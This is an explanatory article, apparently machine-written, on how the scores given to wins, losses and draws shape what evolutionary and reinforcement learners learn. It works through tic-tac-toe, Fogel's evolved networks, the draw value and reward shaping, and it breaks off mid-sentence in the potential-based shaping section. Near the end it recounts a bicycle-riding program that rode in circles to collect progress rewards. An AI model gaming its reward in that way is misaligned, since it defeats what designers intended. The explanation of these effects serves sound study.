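# How the scores given to wins, losses and draws shape what game-playing learners learn

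## What does it mean to specify a reward for a game?

A computer program can learn to play a game without examples of good moves. After each game, a learning procedure changes the program to make good results more likely. The procedure needs each result as a number, but the rules of a game seldom provide one. They determine who has won, but not how much better a win is than a draw, or how much worse a loss is, so someone has to choose the numbers. These are the *outcome scores*, written in the order {win, loss, draw}, so that {+1, −1, 0} means one point for a win, minus one for a loss and nothing for a draw.

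The scores given to wins, losses and draws are the learner's only information about which results are good, so changing them can change what it learns. David Fogel, a researcher in evolutionary computation, varied these scores for programs learning tic-tac-toe. The game is a good place to start because it is small enough to check every claim about it by hand or with a short program.

### Tic-tac-toe and its drawn value

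Two players, X and O, take turns marking the squares of a three-by-three grid. By convention, X goes first. The first player to complete a row, column or diagonal wins, and a full board with no such line is a draw. If rotations and reflections count as the same position, there are only 765 positions, so a computer can search all of them.

The search shows that neither side can force a win. If both play correctly, the game ends in a draw, and a player loses only after making a mistake. Yet only 3 of the 138 distinct final positions are draws, while X has won in 91 and O in 44.

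The mistake can come as early as O's first move. If the squares are numbered 1 to 9, left to right and top to bottom, suppose X opens in the corner at 1. Only the centre is safe among O's eight possible replies. Say O takes another corner, 3. X plays 7, which threatens to complete the left-hand column, so O must block at 4. X then plays 9 and threatens to win at both 5 and 8, which players call a fork. O can block only one of them, so it loses. O's only mistake was its first move, because it had no better move available after that.

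In tic-tac-toe, a player that never errs will never lose, but how often it wins depends on the opponent. Opening in a corner, in the centre or on an edge leads to a draw against correct play. The three openings aren't equally good against an opponent who replies at random, because a corner opening leaves only one safe reply out of eight, while a centre or edge opening leaves four. "Play correctly" therefore allows more than one way of playing, and which is best depends on both the opponent and the scores.

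### Two kinds of learner

A *policy* is the rule a learner uses to choose its moves. In tic-tac-toe, a complete policy gives a move, or a set of probabilities over moves, for every position the player could face. The policy might be a lookup table or a neural network. A learner can improve its policy from results alone in two broad ways.

An *evolutionary* learner starts with a population of policies, often random ones, and has each of them play many games. It adds up each policy's outcome scores to get its *fitness*. In the *selection* step, it keeps the policies with high fitness and discards the rest. It then makes copies of the survivors with small random changes, and the next generation plays. Policies don't change while they play, so all the learning happens between generations, through which policies survive and how their copies vary.

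A *reinforcement* learner usually keeps one policy and adjusts it using the rewards that follow its moves. A reward is a number received after a move, and the goal is a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. In tic-tac-toe, the natural choice is to give a reward of zero after every move except the last, so the rewards over a game add up to the outcome score. Donald Michie's matchbox machine MENACE, from the early 1960s, learned the game on this general principle, using coloured beads instead of a computer.

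Many reinforcement learners estimate *values* and use them to choose moves, instead of adjusting the policy directly. The value of a position is the total reward the learner can expect from there to the end of the game, given how it and its opponent play. A position halfway through a game of tic-tac-toe brings no reward, but it has a high value if it usually leads to a win.

Here is how a simple version works. The program keeps a table with one number per position, its current estimate of that position's value. Suppose the outcome scores are {1, 0, 0}. The value of a position is then the probability of winning from it. Finished games have known entries, 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and every other entry starts at 0.5 as a guess. Most of the time the program picks the move that leads to the highest entry. Occasionally it picks some other move at random, since otherwise it might never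 visit positions that its first guesses had underrated. After each ordinary move it shifts the entry for the earlier position a little way towards the entry for the later one:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[V(s') - V(s)]$$

Here $s$ is the earlier position, $s'$ is the later one, and $\alpha$ is a small fraction that sets the size of the step. If $\alpha = 0.1$ and the program wins its first game, the value of the last position before the win rises from 0.5 to 0.55, a tenth of the way to 1. Every earlier position stays at 0.5, because the position after it was also at 0.5 when the update happened. If the program wins again by the same route, the last position rises to 0.595 and the one before it rises to 0.505. Each further win by that route raises one more earlier position above 0.5.

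The table converges on the true chances of winning under the learner's best play if there are enough games, the step size shrinks properly and the opponent's way of playing stays fixed. These are the chances against that particular opponent, so the learner may come to seek positions that a stronger player would punish. A program that assumes perfect replies would avoid such positions even if the actual opponent went wrong there every time.

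In *self-play*, the learner plays against itself or other learners, so its opponents change during training. A position that was worth a lot earlier may be worth little later.

A two-player game is *zero-sum* if the players' scores always add up to zero, so that one gains only what the other loses. Tic-tac-toe is zero-sum if both players receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. If a loss instead scores −5, a decisive game adds up to −4 while a draw still adds up to 0. The rules of tic-tac-toe are the same, but the two learners now have a common interest in drawing that they did not have before. Games like chess and tic-tac-toe, which people often call zero-sum without qualification, are therefore zero-sum for a learner only if the designer's scores make them so.

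### Credit assignment

In the fork game above, O receives a single number at the end, say −1. O made three moves before X completed a line: the losing reply in the corner, a forced block, and a block against one of X's two threats. Only the first was a mistake, but the −1 doesn't identify which move that was.

Researchers call this the *credit assignment problem*. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the problem of learning from a finite amount of experience how much an action influenced an outcome. The survey traces the problem to Marvin Minsky, who observed in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". Delay and luck both make the problem harder. Suppose O gives the same bad reply in the corner, but X fails to see the fork and later blunders. O wins,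 and that bad reply gets some of the credit. The survey points out that late and noisy feedback makes it hard to tell lucky outcomes from those that good decisions caused.

The table of values reduces the effect of luck by averaging results over many games. One lucky win raises the entry for the position after the bad reply, but if the opponent usually finds the fork, later losses lower it again. The entries for positions after the reply in the centre settle at higher values, so the program comes to choose the centre. It can do this without working out why the corner is bad, but it has to pass through these positions often enough for the luck to average out.

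An evolutionary learner applies the score to the whole player rather than to individual moves, so even parts of the policy that were never used get credit or blame. A player that survives may keep a terrible response to a position that didn't arise in any of its games. Selection still works, because players with bad responses to *common* positions lose more often and tend to drop out, but this is a very indirect way to correct a single move. It also takes many games to produce one judgement per player, whereas the table above changes during every game.

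Evolution throws away a lot of useful information from within each game when it is applied to tic-tac-toe with the full board in view. But that information can mislead a program that cannot see the complete state of play. Two different situations may look identical to it, and a value table will combine them into one wrong number. Evolution avoids this particular error because it judges the player by its total score.

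Credit assignment remains a problem in larger systems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, describes it in training language models, where a long answer may get only one reward, at the end, which makes it hard to tell which words led to it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, gives the example of a model that uses outside software over many steps. If the model makes one wrong call at the third step, the dozens of correct actions after it get the same penalty as the mistake.

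### Rules, scores and intended behaviour

Much confusion about rewards in games comes from failing to distinguish between the rules, the outcome scores and the behaviour the designer hopes to see.

The rules of a game determine which moves are legal and which final positions count as wins, losses and draws. The designer of a learner normally takes the rules as given but chooses the score for each outcome, and the same rules allow infinitely many choices. The designer may want a player that never loses, or one that beats beginners quickly, but can convey this intended behaviour to the learning procedure only through the scores.

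The rules of a game leave open how much a win, a draw or a loss should score. In a made-up example, two players, Bold and Careful, each play 100 games against the same opponents.

| | Wins | Losses | Draws | Total under {+1, −1, 0} | Total under {+1, −5, 0} | Total under {+5, −1, 0} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 60 | 20 | 20 | 40 | −40 | 280 |
| Careful | 45 | 5 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 220 |

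Careful and Bold tie under the plain scores. Careful has the higher fitness if a loss subtracts five points, and Bold does if a win adds five, even though every move in the 200 games is the same. If an evolutionary algorithm could keep only one of them, these scores, which the rules of the game don't set, would determine which one became the parent of the next generation.

The gap between the scores and the intended behaviour is harder for the designer to see, because they know what they meant. The scores {1, 0, 0} count a draw as no better than a loss. This is sensible against a weak opponent, because the learner can win and is rewarded only for winning. Against a perfect opponent, the learner can never win, so it gets 0 whether it draws or loses and has no reason to learn to defend. A designer who wanted "good tic-tac-toe" would probably call the result a failure of learning, though the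 program has done as well as its scores allow. None of the scores in the table depend on speed, either. X gets the same score for winning with its third mark or its fifth, so a designer who hopes for quick wins has not specified them.

### What a change in the scores can affect

Changing the scores can change the resulting players in three ways. The scores may alter *selection pressure*, which is how strongly a difference in play affects a player's chance of surviving to the next generation. In the made-up case, Bold and Careful tied under one set of scores and were 60 points apart under each of the others. The scores may also alter how fast a learner improves early on, when it plays badly, gets some results far more often than others, and has little else to learn from. And they may alter the final strategy, which is the policy that would perform best if training continued for as long as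 it was useful.

Scores can affect which policy is best, how quickly a learner finds it, or both. Two sets of scores might favour exactly the same policy but lead to very different learning speeds. They might also favour different policies that look alike for the first few thousand games. If an experiment stops early and finds one group of players ahead, its result combines both effects, and separating them takes either longer training or mathematical analysis.

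## What happened when the scores were changed for evolving tic-tac-toe players?

David Fogel evolved neural networks to play tic-tac-toe under three sets of scores for a win, loss and draw, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. He introduced the method in *Using evolutionary programing to create neural networks* (1993), and he and Kumar Chellapilla described the results for all three sets in *Evolution, Neural Networks, Games, and Intelligence* (1999). The plain scores were {+1, −1, 0}. The loss-heavy scores, {+1, −10, 0}, made a loss ten times as bad, and the win-heavy scores, {+10, −1, 0}, made a win ten times as good. If the scores are rescaled so that a loss is 0 and a win is 1, a draw is worth 1/2 under the plain scores, 10/11 under the loss-heavy scores and 1/11 under the win-heavy scores.

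### How the networks evolved

Each player was a small neural network, a formula with adjustable numbers called weights that turns a board into a move. Its nine inputs, one per square, were 1 for an X, −1 for an O and 0 for an empty square. The inputs fed between one and ten hidden nodes, each of which multiplied them by its weights, added them up with a constant called a bias, and squashed the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Nine output nodes, one per square, did the same with the values from the hidden nodes. The network played in the empty square with the highest output, so it couldn't make an illegal move. It didn't search ahead. With one hidden node it had 28 weights and biases, and with ten it had 199.

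The evolving networks always moved first. All nine inputs are 0 on an empty board, so a given network opens every game on the same square.

A trial started with 50 networks, each with a random number of hidden nodes and random weights between −0.5 and 0.5. Each of these parents produced one offspring, a copy that differed through two kinds of mutation:

- Every weight and bias changed by a small random amount, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05.
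- Half the time, the copy also gained or lost a hidden node, with equal chances and never going outside the range from one to ten. A new node started with all its weights at 0, so it had no effect on play until later mutations changed them. Losing a node could change many moves at once.

All 100 networks, parents and offspring, then played against a fixed program. On 10% of its moves this opponent picked an open square at random. Otherwise it followed these rules in order:

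1. Complete a line, if possible.
2. Block a line that X is about to complete.
3. If some line holds an O and two open squares, play in one of those two squares.
4. Play in any open square.

The opponent checks only for immediate wins and threats, so it doesn't guard against forks. A network that has learned X's moves in the fork game from the previous section wins every time play follows that game, even if the opponent never moves at random.

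Each network played 32 games. According to Chellapilla and Fogel, the opponent's first move cycled through all eight possible replies to the network's opening, one per game, and its later moves followed its rules. Each network therefore faced every reply four times and couldn't score well just because the awkward ones never came up. The opponent's random moves added variety later in the game. In a game that fills the board, the opponent moves three more times after its scheduled reply. Each of those moves has a 10% chance of being random, so the chance that at least one is random is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

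The program compared each network's total over the 32 games with the totals of ten other networks that it picked at random, and gave the network a point for each total no higher than its own. The 50 networks with the most points became the next parents. This comparison used only the order of the totals, not the size of the gaps between them, so the same networks would have survived if Fogel had doubled all three scores.

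Each set of scores had 30 trials of 800 generations. That comes to about 230 million games of tic-tac-toe across the whole experiment.

### The reported results

Chellapilla and Fogel presented two kinds of evidence for each set of scores, a learning curve and a game tree. The learning curve plots the best network's total score in each generation, averaged over the 30 trials, with 95% confidence limits that are narrow when the trials have similar results. The game tree shows every game that one evolved network could play against the opponent with the 10% random moves switched off. It has eight main branches, one for each of O's replies to the opening move.

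When a win scored +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, the trials were fairly consistent, with confidence limits close to the average. The displayed network forced a win in four of the eight branches and could lose in two.

Under the loss-heavy scores {+1, −10, 0}, the curve rose faster at first. The displayed network never lost, but it didn't force a win in any branch. It could still win games because the opponent often chose at random among several squares, some of which were mistakes. Chellapilla and Fogel's explanation was that networks prone to losing disappeared early, and selection then sorted the survivors by how often they won. They thought this network's play clearly reflected the scores.

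Under the win-heavy scores {+10, −1, 0}, the curve rose at about the same rate as under the plain scores, with wider confidence limits. The displayed network couldn't win all its games unless the opponent's random moves helped it.

The curves don't establish that a heavy penalty for losing makes a learner improve faster, nor do the game trees establish that the learner ends up more cautious. Both are natural interpretations and could well be true.

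### Why the learning curves are hard to compare

The three curves are in different units. Here is how much a network's total rises when the result of a single game improves:

| Change in one game | {+1, −1, 0} | {+1, −10, 0} | {+10, −1, 0} |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loss becomes a draw | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| A draw becomes a win | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| A loss becomes a win | 2 | 11 | 11 |

Random networks lose often, so much of the early improvement consists of losing less. Suppose the best network in one generation has 8 wins, 16 losses and 8 draws, and the best some generations later has 8 wins, 8 losses and 16 draws. The total rises from −8 to 0 under the plain scores, from −152 to −72 under the loss-heavy scores, and from 64 to 72 under the win-heavy scores. The same improvement in play therefore adds 80 points under the loss-heavy scores and only 8 under each of the others.

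Rescaling each curve to its full range would not really fix this. Totals can run from −32 to 32 under the plain scores, from −320 to 32 under the loss-heavy scores and from −32 to 320 under the win-heavy scores. The same improvement covers 12.5%, 23% and 2% of those ranges, respectively. The loss-heavy curve is still the steepest, because the difference between losing and drawing makes up most of its range.

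The second round of selection makes the problem even clearer. A fourth set of scores, {+10, −10, 0}, would rank the networks exactly as the plain scores do. With the same random numbers, it would produce the same players in every generation, yet its learning curve would be ten times as steep.

The win-heavy curve had about the same rate of improvement as the plain one, but the two are in different units, so their similar slopes don't show that the networks were improving equally fast at tic-tac-toe. The win-heavy curve's confidence limits were wider partly because a win was worth ten points more than a draw instead of one, as Chellapilla and Fogel pointed out. If the final networks almost never lose, and their number of wins has a standard deviation of 2 across the 30 trials, the confidence limits are about 0.75 points either side of the average under the plain scores and 7.5 points under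 the win-heavy scores, though the players vary by the same amount.

The curves also show the *best* total among 100 networks, which is partly luck, and the amount of luck depends on the scores. If 100 identical networks each won 50% of their games, drew 40% and lost 10%, with every game independent, each would average 16 − 32 = −16 over 32 games under the loss-heavy scores. But each would have a 3.4% chance of not losing any of those games, so about three of the hundred would finish unbeaten, with totals of around 18. The curve would show one of those totals, which is more than 30 points above the networks' true average. Under the plain scores, the same networks would average about 13 and the luckiest would get about 22, so the curve would be only about 9 points too high.

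A fair comparison would plot the rates of wins, losses and draws in each generation, averaged over the trials, for all three sets of scores. "Faster early improvement" could then have a precise meaning, such as the loss rate falling below 10% after fewer generations. The plot would also show whether the win rate fell in the meantime. Each plotted network should play new games that weren't used to select it, so that lucky results during selection don't distort the rates. Calculating the rates exactly would be even better. The network always makes the same move in the same position and the opponent's rules are known, so there are few enough possible games for a program to go through them all and weight each by its probability.

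None of this would have needed new experiments, only a record of each network's wins, losses and ties. Skycak (2022), in *Reimplementing Fogel's Tic-Tac-Toe Paper*, gives students a template for a debugging log that lists these counts next to each network's total score. One sample entry has 10 wins, 20 losses and 2 ties, for a total of −190. The same record would total −10 under the plain scores and 80 under the win-heavy ones.

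The claim about early learning is probably right in some form, though this is a guess. Under {+1, −10, 0}, one loss cancels ten wins, so networks that lose often should drop out sooner. How much sooner can't be determined from the published curves.

### What one network from each set can show

There is less evidence about final strategy. Chellapilla and Fogel showed one network for each set of scores, from one of 30 trials. If half of all final networks never lost, whichever scores were used, then picking one at random from each set would still, a quarter of the time, produce a plain-score network that can lose and a loss-heavy network that can't. The two networks illustrate a difference that the scores might cause, but they are too few to measure it.

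To measure the effect of changing the scores, one could draw the game tree for each of the 90 final networks and count the branches where the network forces a win and those where it can lose. If, for example, 25 of the 30 networks evolved with a heavier penalty for losing never lost, compared with 10 of the 30 evolved with plain scores, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce that difference. Fogel had these networks, and a modern computer could count the branches in moments.

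Only the centre is a safe reply to a corner opening, so a network that opens in a corner and plays correctly can force a win against any of O's other seven replies. A win earns the maximum under all three sets of scores, so forcing a win is optimal in those seven cases whichever set is used.

In the remaining branch, such a player can win some games without taking risks. Say X opens at 1, O replies in the centre at 5, and X takes the opposite corner, 9. O has no win to complete and nothing to block, so it picks at random from the six open squares, all of which share an open line with its mark in the centre. A third of the time it picks a corner, say 3, which threatens to complete the diagonal at 7. X blocks at 7, which creates a fork with threats at 4 and 8. If O picks an edge instead, the game is a draw unless a later random move spoils O's defence. Altogether, this player would win just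 under 30 of its 32 games on average and lose none.

So this opponent mostly doesn't force a choice between safety and winning, even though the two displayed networks seem to represent one. The loss-heavy network avoided losses but missed forced wins that it could have taken without giving up any safety. The plain-score network also missed some forced wins, and it could lose. Neither had reached the best strategy for its own scores. The two trees show how far two particular runs had got after 800 generations, or perhaps what a network with at most ten hidden nodes can manage.

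The opening may explain part of the difference. Each network has just one opening, and correct play can force seven wins after a corner opening but only four after a centre or edge opening. A mutation that switches to a better opening also puts the network in positions that it has never been selected to play, so its total may well fall at first and the offspring may not survive. A trial could therefore get stuck with whichever opening its early survivors happened to share. If so, two displayed networks could differ a lot for reasons unrelated to the scores. Sorting the 90 final networks by opening square would be an easy way to check this.

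"Never loses" also has a narrow meaning in these results. The network always moves first, and the tree covers only the moves the rule-based opponent makes when it isn't moving at random. A person could steer the game into other positions, and the tree doesn't show how the network would respond there.

### Replications and other evolved players

No one seems to have published a replication of the three-way comparison. The closest thing is Skycak's guide, a book chapter that teaches students the method as preparation for Blondie24, the checkers program that Chellapilla and Fogel evolved later. It covers only the {+1, −10, 0} scoring and describes the learning curve that a working program should produce.

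The guide differs from the 1999 account in a few details. It specifies 20 trials instead of 30. In the second round, a network earns a point only when its rival's total is lower, not when they tie, which probably matters little because both rules favor higher totals. The opponent chooses its reply to the opening by its ordinary rules, which amount to a random choice at that stage, instead of following a schedule of all eight replies. A particular reply then has about a 1.4% chance of never coming up in 32 games, so luck affects the totals slightly more.

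Skycak also found an ambiguity in the 1993 paper, which says that the networks with the highest performance in the second round survive. This could literally mean only those that tie for the top score, in which case the population would shrink quickly. Skycak keeps the top 50 instead, which fits the constant population size in the 1999 account. Anyone who has finished the exercise could run the missing comparison by changing one number to get the plain scores and two to get the win-heavy ones.

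Of the other studies of evolved tic-tac-toe players that bear on Fogel's results, the most useful is *In search of no-loss strategies for the game of Tic-tac-toe* (Bhatt, Varshney and Deb, 2008). It used a genetic algorithm, a kind of evolutionary search, to find strategies that never lose. The search found more than 72,000; *Generalised agent for solving higher board states of tic tac toe* (2022) gives the count as 72,657. Bhatt and colleagues then used what they learned from these strategies to develop specialised ones with a high ratio of wins to draws.

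A huge number of strategies never lose, and some of them win far more often than others. A loss penalty helps a learner reach one of these strategies, but after that only the difference between the scores for a win and a draw can push it towards those that win more often. Under {+1, −10, 0}, a win still scores one point more than a draw, but the displayed network hadn't moved very far towards those strategies.

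Another concern is that Fogel's networks played against a fixed opponent. *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag*, a paper on evolving players for a chasing game, notes that players evolved against a fixed expert can overfit, learning that opponent's habits instead of the game. It credits Angeline's work on tic-tac-toe with the alternative of scoring players by games against each other. In *Competitive Environments Evolve Better Solutions for Complex Tasks*, Angeline and Pollack (1993) argued that such competition can train players more robustly than a fixed measure and doesn't require the designer to have a good player already. Fogel's networks could easily have overfit, because their opponent never anticipated forks and so they were rewarded for any plan that led to one. The scores might have quite different effects against an opponent that defends properly.

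Testing the finished players against new opponents would help detect this. Al-Khateeb (2012), in *An evolutionary tic-tac-toe player*, tested an evolved network against a perfect program, a nearly perfect one that moved at random 10% of the time, and five people of differing ability, and called the results promising. In a student project, Morelli evolved a population of networks in which one could tie with a perfect player but the average network did much worse. That gap is another reason to distrust a curve that follows only the best network in each generation. Ling and Lam, in *Playing Tic-Tac-Toe Using Genetic Neural Network with Double Transfer functions*, also trained a tic-tac-toe network with a genetic algorithm, but they were studying a new design for the network's nodes, not the scores.

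## Which changes to the scores change the best strategy?

The networks Fogel displayed hadn't reached the best strategies for their own scores, so their games can't show which strategy each set of scores favours. That question has an exact answer that doesn't depend on how the networks learn. Many changes to the scores for wins, losses and draws don't change the best strategy. The rest change it by changing a single number, which measures how good a draw is compared with a win and a loss.

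### Scaling and shifting the scores

Suppose a strategy wins a fraction $W$ of its games against some opponent, loses a fraction $L$ and draws a fraction $D$. If the outcome scores are $\{w, l, d\}$, its expected score per game is

$$E = wW + lL + dD$$

Now multiply all three scores by a positive number $a$ and then add a constant $b$ to each. The three fractions add up to 1, so the new expected score is

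$$E' = (aw+b)W + (al+b)L + (ad+b)D = aE + b$$

Multiplying all three scores by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, leaves the best strategy unchanged because every strategy's expected score changes in the same way. For example, adding 1 to each of the plain scores {+1, −1, 0} and then halving the results gives {1, 0, ½}, the usual scoring in chess tournaments. The multiplier has to be positive because multiplying by −1 would make the worst strategy the best. The constant has to be added to all three scores because adding a point for draws alone can change which strategy is best.

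In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found the same freedom in their theory of utility. If a person's choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions, one can give each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. The choices determine these numbers except for the zero point and the size of the unit, which are also the two things that differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

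The result assumes that every strategy plays the same number of games. If a learner had an hour to play as many games as it could finish, adding a point to every score would reward it for finishing quickly, even by losing. A similar problem comes up within a single game when the learner gets a reward for each move.

### The draw value

Since the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, three outcome scores contain only one number that can affect which strategy is best. To find it, subtract the loss score from all three and divide by the gap between a win and a loss. A loss becomes 0, a win becomes 1, and a draw becomes the *draw value*:

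$$v = \frac{d-l}{w-l}$$

| Scores {win, loss, draw} | Draw value | Extra wins that make up for one extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| {+1, −1, 0}, Fogel's plain scores | 1/2 | 1 |
| {+1, −2, 0} | 2/3 | 2 |
| {+1, −10, 0}, loss-heavy | 10/11 | 10 |
| {+10, −1, 0}, win-heavy | 1/11 | 1/10 |
| {3, 0, 1}, football leagues | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The last column assumes that the extra wins and losses all replace draws. Turning a draw into a win raises the score by $w - d$ and turning a draw into a loss lowers it by $d - l$, so the figure is $(d - l)/(w - d)$.

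Some sets of scores look different but have the same best strategy. Dividing the win-heavy scores {+10, −1, 0} by ten gives {+1, −0.1, 0}, so making a win ten times as good has the same effect as making a loss a tenth as bad. Fogel's win-heavy networks could equally be described as networks that were barely penalized for losing.

The draw value is also the chance of winning at which a gamble becomes worth taking. Say a chess player can force a draw by checking the opponent's king forever, or can give up a piece for an attack. The attack wins with probability $p$ and otherwise loses. It has the higher expected score if

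$$pw + (1-p)l > d$$

Moving $l$ to the other side and dividing by $w - l$ turns this into $p > v$. Under the plain scores, the player should attack if the attack wins more than half the time. Under the loss-heavy scores, the attack must win more than 91% of the time, and under the win-heavy scores, a little over 9% is enough. A football team that is level late in a match and cares only about its expected league points should give up a certain draw for any gamble that wins more than a third of the time.

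Real gambles can also end in a draw. If the attack wins with probability $p$, loses with probability $r$ and otherwise draws, the draws count equally on both sides of the comparison and cancel. The attack is then worth making if $p/(p+r) > v$, that is, if wins make up more than a fraction $v$ of the decisive results.

A designer can use the rule in reverse to choose the scores. If the program should give up a certain draw only for at least an 80% chance of winning, the draw value should be 0.8, and {+1, −4, 0} or {1, 0, 0.8} will work equally well. This seems better than asking how bad a loss feels, because a probability doesn't depend on a choice of units.

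### An example over 32 games

Suppose two players each play 32 games against the same opponent, as Fogel's networks did. The attacking player wins 20, loses 4 and draws 8. The defensive player wins 8, loses none and draws 24.

| Scores | Attacking player's total | Defensive player's total |
|---|---|---|
| {+1, −1, 0} | 16 | 8 |
| {+1, −10, 0} | −20 | 8 |
| {+10, −1, 0} | 196 | 80 |

The attacking player leads by 8 points under the plain scores and by 116 under the win-heavy ones, so switching between those two doesn't change the order. The defensive player leads under the loss-heavy scores.

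If a loss is rescaled to 0, a win to 1 and a draw to $v$, the attacking player totals $20 + 8v$ and the defensive player totals $8 + 24v$. These totals are equal when $v = 3/4$, which corresponds to scores of {+1, −3, 0}, under which both players total 8. The attacking player is therefore ahead when the loss penalty is below 3, and the defensive player is ahead when it is above 3, as it is by a wide margin with Fogel's penalty of 10. For another pair of players, the order might switch at a penalty of 1.5 or 50, or not at all.

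If one player wins at least as often as another and loses no more often, it scores at least as well at every draw value from 0 to 1. Changing the draw value can therefore reverse the order of two players only when one of them both wins more and loses more. Bold and Careful, the made-up players from the first section, are such a pair. With a draw worth $v$, Bold's 60 wins and 20 draws total $60 + 20v$, and Careful's 45 wins and 50 draws total $45 + 50v$. These totals are equal only at $v = 1/2$, which is why the two players tied under the plain scores.

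These sums also give an exact meaning to the idea that a heavier loss penalty favours caution. The rescaled expected score is $W + vD$, and since $D = 1 - W - L$, this is the same as

$$(1-v)\,W + v\,(1-L)$$

This expected score is a weighted average of how often the player wins and how often it avoids losing. Raising the draw value moves weight from the first to the second, so the best strategy at a higher draw value never wins or loses more often than the best strategy at a lower one. For example, a strategy that wins more often than the best one at the lower draw value must also lose more often, or it would have scored higher there. Raising the draw value then puts it further behind.

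So the best strategy under scores of {+1, −10, 0} can't be more reckless than the best one under {+1, −1, 0}, as long as the opponent and the available strategies are the same. The two may well be the same strategy. A learner that stops short of the best strategy, though, could depart from this pattern in either direction.

### Perfect play depends only on the order

The sizes of the scores don't affect what a perfect player can guarantee in a game without chance or hidden information. To find the guaranteed result in tic-tac-toe, a program labels every finished game as a win for X, a draw or a win for O, then works backwards. If it is X's turn and at least one move leads to a win for X, the program labels the position a win for X. If no move wins but at least one draws, it labels the position a draw, and if every move loses, it labels the position a win for O. The program treats O's turns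 the same way, with the preferences reversed.

The labeling procedure never adds or averages scores. It requires only that each player prefer a win to a draw and a draw to a loss, which is true under all three of Fogel's scorings, even though two of them are not zero-sum. It therefore labels the empty board a "draw" whether a loss scores −1 or −10.

In a lecture at UC Berkeley, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song used the payoffs 0, 40, 20 and 30 to illustrate the difference between planning for the worst case and averaging. One move leads to either 0 or 40, and another leads to either 20 or 30. A player that expects the worst picks the second move, which guarantees 20. A player that expects a coin flip to decide the outcome also picks it, because it averages 25 rather than 20. Squaring the payoffs keeps them in the same order, but the first move then leads to 0 or 1,600 and the second to 400 or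 900. The player that expects the worst still picks the second move, which guarantees 400. The player that expects a coin flip switches to the first, because it averages 800 rather than 650.

Changing the order of the scores can change the best strategy. If a draw scored 2 and a win 1, a perfect player would turn down forced wins to get draws.

Perfect play also leaves many choices tied. All three kinds of opening in tic-tac-toe, for example, guarantee a draw. The sizes of the scores matter again when the opponent can make mistakes. In the chess example, suppose the opponent has a defence that refutes the attack. A player that assumes perfect replies will take the draw at any draw value between 0 and 1. But if this opponent misses the defence 60% of the time, attacking is better than taking the draw under the plain scores and worse under the loss-heavy scores. Learners that improve by playing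 imperfect opponents face such decisions throughout training.

Limited capacity has a similar effect even against a perfect opponent. Suppose a small network can't distinguish two equally common positions, so it has to play the same move in both. One move wins in the first position and loses in the second. Another move draws in both. A larger network would win the first position and draw the second whatever the sizes of the scores. For the small network, the first move wins half the time and loses half the time, so it is worth 1/2, while the second always draws and is worth $v$. It should play the first move only if $v$ is below 1/2. The scores therefore determine which mistakes the small network should make, and this probably applied to some of Fogel's small networks.

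In games with chance, the sizes of the scores matter even when both players are perfect. Suppose the last turn of a dice game offers a choice between accepting a draw and rolling one die, which wins on a five or six and loses otherwise. The chance of winning the roll is one in three, however skilled the player is. A perfect player should accept the draw under the plain scores and roll under the win-heavy scores. Under football's scores, the two choices are equally good. The sizes also matter in games with hidden information, because a player that doesn't know the opponent's cards has to average over what they might be.

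### A constant reward for every move

So far the learner has received only one number per game, at the end. Learning from that alone is slow, so designers often add rewards during play. This is called *reward shaping*, and it can change the best strategy in ways that are harder to spot.

Even a small reward that is the same for every move can change the best strategy. Adding a constant to all three outcome scores doesn't change it, because every game has exactly one result. But games vary in length, so a constant reward per move adds more to long games than to short ones. In tic-tac-toe, for example, X makes between three and five marks. The next table shows the effect of adding each of three different rewards per mark to the plain scores.

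| Result for X | Marks made by X | No reward per mark | −0.1 per mark | −0.6 per mark | +0.6 per mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick win | 3 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.8 | 2.8 |
| Slow win | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | −2 | 4 |
| Draw | 5 | 0 | −0.5 | −3 | 3 |
| Quick loss | 3 | −1 | −1.3 | −2.8 | 0.8 |

With −0.1 per mark, X does better to win quickly, which a designer may well want. Wins still beat draws and draws still beat losses, but on a scale where a quick loss is 0 and a quick win is 1, a draw is now worth 0.4 rather than 0.5, so X should be slightly more willing to risk a loss for a win. With −0.6 per mark, a quick loss is better than a draw, and a player with no hope of winning should lose as soon as possible. With +0.6 per mark, a draw beats a quick win. Any positive reward per mark makes a slow win better than a quick one, so X has a reason to leave a line unfinished for as long as it is safe.

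Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the extreme case, in which the only reward is the same fixed amount at every step. The task is then to make the episode last as long as possible if the reward is positive, and to end it as soon as possible if the reward is negative.

Discounting makes the length of a game matter too, even if the only reward comes at the end. Many reinforcement learners multiply a reward that comes $t$ steps later by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is less than 1, so later rewards count for less. Adding a constant to all the outcome scores can then change the best strategy. Suppose X can either gamble on a win or a loss at its third mark, with probability $p$ of winning, or play on to a certain draw at its fifth, with $\gamma = 0.9$ per mark. Under {+1, −1, 0},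 the draw is worth 0 whenever it comes, so the gamble is better if it wins more than 50% of the time. Adding 1 to each score gives {2, 0, 1}. The delayed draw is then worth $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$ and the gamble is worth $0.9^2 \times 2p = 1.62p$, so the gamble is better if it wins more than about 40.5% of the time. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number still leaves the best strategy unchanged.

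### Shaping that leaves the best strategy alone

Rewards for progress can go wrong more dramatically. In the 1990s, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, and rewarded it for progress. Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the program learned to ride in circles. Riding towards the goal earned a reward and riding away from it carried no penalty, so each lap earned it more reward.

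Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid such problems. The designer first chooses a *potential*, a function $\Phi$ that gives every position a number, usually a rough guess at how promising it is. When a move leads from position $s$ to position $s'$, the learner receives an extra reward of

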